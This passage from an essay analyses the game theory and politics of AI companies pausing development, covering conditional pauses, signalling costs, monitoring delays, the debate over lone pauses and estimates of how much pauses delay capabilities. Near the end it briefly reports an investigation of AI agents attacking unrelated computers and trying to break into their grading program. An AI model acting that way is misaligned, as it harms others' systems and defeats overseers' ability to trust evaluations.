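A firm can pause, watch its rivals and resume if none of them follows, as Irving proposes. A rival then can't expect to race against a paused competitor for long, so in effect it has to choose between both racing and both pausing. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers both pausing (0.50) to both racing (0.28). It also has reason to believe that the first firm would resume, because a firm does better by racing if its rival is racing.

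This reasoning depends on the game lasting long enough. Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma once for each generation of models, and never cooperate again after one has cheated. A firm that cheats gains 0.07 in that round and loses about 0.23 in every later one. Both keep cooperating if they value the next round at least 24 percent as much as the present one. If it takes four rounds to notice cheating, they must value each round at least 70 percent as much as the one before. If winning one round decides the whole race, there is no later round in which to punish a cheat.

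A firm also loses less from a failed pause if the pause is conditional. Suppose two firms are racing in the assurance game and payoffs build up evenly over time. Pausing for good is worthwhile for one firm only if there is at least a 16 percent chance that the other will follow. If the firm instead pauses for a tenth of the race and then resumes unless the other has followed, a 2 percent chance is enough.

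But a pause is a weak signal if the firm that pauses loses little by it. Suppose a firm doesn't know whether its rival puts the harm from losing control at 1 or 4. A rival that puts it at 1 would gain about 0.30 by tricking the firm into pausing while the rival raced. A rival that puts it at 4 would gain about 0.68 if both paused. If the rival loses 0.2 by pausing, the firm still can't tell which kind of rival it faces, because a cheat would accept that loss. A loss of 0.4 is convincing, since only a rival that fears the technology would accept it. If a firm can keep its customers, put its staff on other work and catch up afterwards, its pause will be easier to bear but less persuasive.

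Rivals also have to notice the pause. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news of a stop travels slowly enough, two firms may both race until a disaster occurs, even though they would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly. If news travels quickly, both stop, and on average they pass the ceiling only by an amount comparable to the delay.

The New Indian Express doubts that outsiders could observe a slowdown in AI. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't.

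A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In another example by Fudenberg and Koh, disaster would strike after a year on average if development continued, and firms take an average of two years to notice that a rival has stopped. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, neither ever stops.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together or may race until disaster.
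- Above 17 percent, a firm may be willing to stop first. If both think the chance is 50 percent and both are in fact rational, they race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. When firms learn of each other's pauses sooner, a firm that stops first gets a response sooner, but a firm also loses less by letting the other stop first and checking that it has. With trust at about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together if the delay averages more than 2.3 years. If it averages between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again when the average delay is less than about seven months.

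Stopping is permanent in all these results. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, threats to do so could support an earlier stop but could also keep a race going beyond the ceiling. The theory of conditional pauses, the kind AI developers are most likely to consider, is therefore unfinished.

### The argument over pausing alone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote them, take this to mean that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals did, as in an assurance game.

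But all the companies' leaders could say they supported a joint pause even if each company secretly preferred to race while the others paused. In March 2026, the campaign group StopTheRace.ai planned protests asking AI companies to commit to stopping if every other company did. The blog post *Open Thread 424* reports that Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar, while Anthropic had shown interest but made no explicit commitment in its new responsible scaling policy. That policy, revised in February, also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor.

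Anthropic argues that a lone pause would change which company is ahead. This is correct if the pause lasts longer than Anthropic's lead and rivals keep their pace. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that lead to be less than a month when it matters most. Anthropic would then lose first place if it paused for almost any length of time. Under the pause-or-lead rule, the pause would also delay the frontier by less than a month, unless rivals slowed down too.

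But a short lead also weakens the case for staying in front. The blogger Scott Alexander makes that case in *Against SURA*, which criticises the idea that careful companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a definition that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander describes SURA's supporters as thinking that such companies must stop, their employees should quit and countries should restrict AI, whether or not anyone else is likely to follow.

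Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Under his fallback, Plan C, careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to make their AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. Plan C is impossible if the careful companies have already stopped.

If their lead is only a month, though, Plan C gives them only a month for that safety work. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander says a really good version of the plan has a more than 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka replies that it is wild to expect to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, neither a lone pause nor Plan C would provide enough time.

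Plan C also assumes that the companies regarded as careful are in fact more careful than their rivals. CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy but accepts that its models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If so, it matters who leads, and Armstrong's model is misleading because it treats the teams as equal. But a difference between two companies' current models is weak evidence about how either company would behave with a much more powerful system and a rival close behind.

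Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail, that the fallback therefore matters, and that Plan C would be damaged if every careful company stopped. But he doubts that this settles what one company or employee should do, and he expects reasonable versions of stopping to help even Plan C on balance. He thinks people who leave AI companies and explain why obviously raise awareness. He also rejects the moral argument that it is fine to build something that might kill everyone because somebody else would build it otherwise.

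Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as a nationalist plan to win the race, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. In an assurance game, Plan C gives a rival a reason to keep racing, because the rival can't easily tell a firm that races in order to be careful from one that races in order to win.

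Some of the dispute arises because people mean different things by a pause. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a pause by both the United States and China, and the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused. Irving says Alexander makes a similar mistake by attacking only the crudest kind of pause by a single firm. In Irving's version, staff move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs, and the firm could return to Plan C if nobody followed.

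Irving argues that a lone pause also has a practical advantage, because the company can define it in terms of its own teams and projects without first negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It can then work with other companies and governments to adapt the definition.

On the other hand, he warns that companies won't necessarily find a conditional pause easier to accept than an unconditional one. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence that takes game theory to interpret, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. If a rival announced a pause, released a model two months later and said the model had finished training before the pause, the first company would have to decide whether that counted as following. With a vague condition, the company could find an excuse to resume early, or it could stay paused for months while its rival raced.

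### Copying in practice

Rivals may copy a firm's restraint even if they don't share its fears. In his second essay on slowing AI, published in November 2026, Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

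Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some candidates may mention the practice only to show they would fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that a company could set this kind of example from second place. By racing to the front, Anthropic encourages its competitors both to race and to copy its safety practices.

This kind of copying probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the benefit of attracting good staff. A company that paused for a long time could lose both its position in the race and some of its researchers.

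Support for slowing down also spreads more easily than an actual slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. In it, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, limits agreed between companies, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that, the news agency ANI reported. But a laboratory with evaluators can still advance as fast as before.

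In his November essay, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day waiting period, during which it wouldn't use a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that such a period, if it applied throughout the rapid progress they expect, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer than the waiting period, presumably because the wait would recur with each new model. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, the first delay rises to about two months and the second to three and a half to five months.

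By contrast, they estimate that delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. So a pause that sounds substantial can have very little direct effect, even before rivals react.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work between July and September 2026, and OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. What their rivals did next is weak evidence of whether restraint works, because the pauses were partial and a company that shelves a model may continue the research behind it. Both companies also stayed in the race, so their rivals had to expect them to resume the paused work.

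If rivals released new models during a pause, that would also prove little about its effect, since most of the research behind those models would have been done before it began. Rivals that slowed down might be reacting to the same evidence of danger rather than copying the firm that paused. In August, for example, the evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Every developer could read it, and several might have become more cautious as a result.

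Even a clean test would need many more cases. Suppose three equal firms together advance the frontier once every two months on average, with advances arriving at random and independently. In three months they would make 1.5 advances on average, or 1 if one firm stopped and the others carried on as before. The chance of seeing no advance is 22 percent without the pause and 37 percent with it. About two dozen such pauses would be needed for the expected shortfall to be twice as large as the typical random variation.
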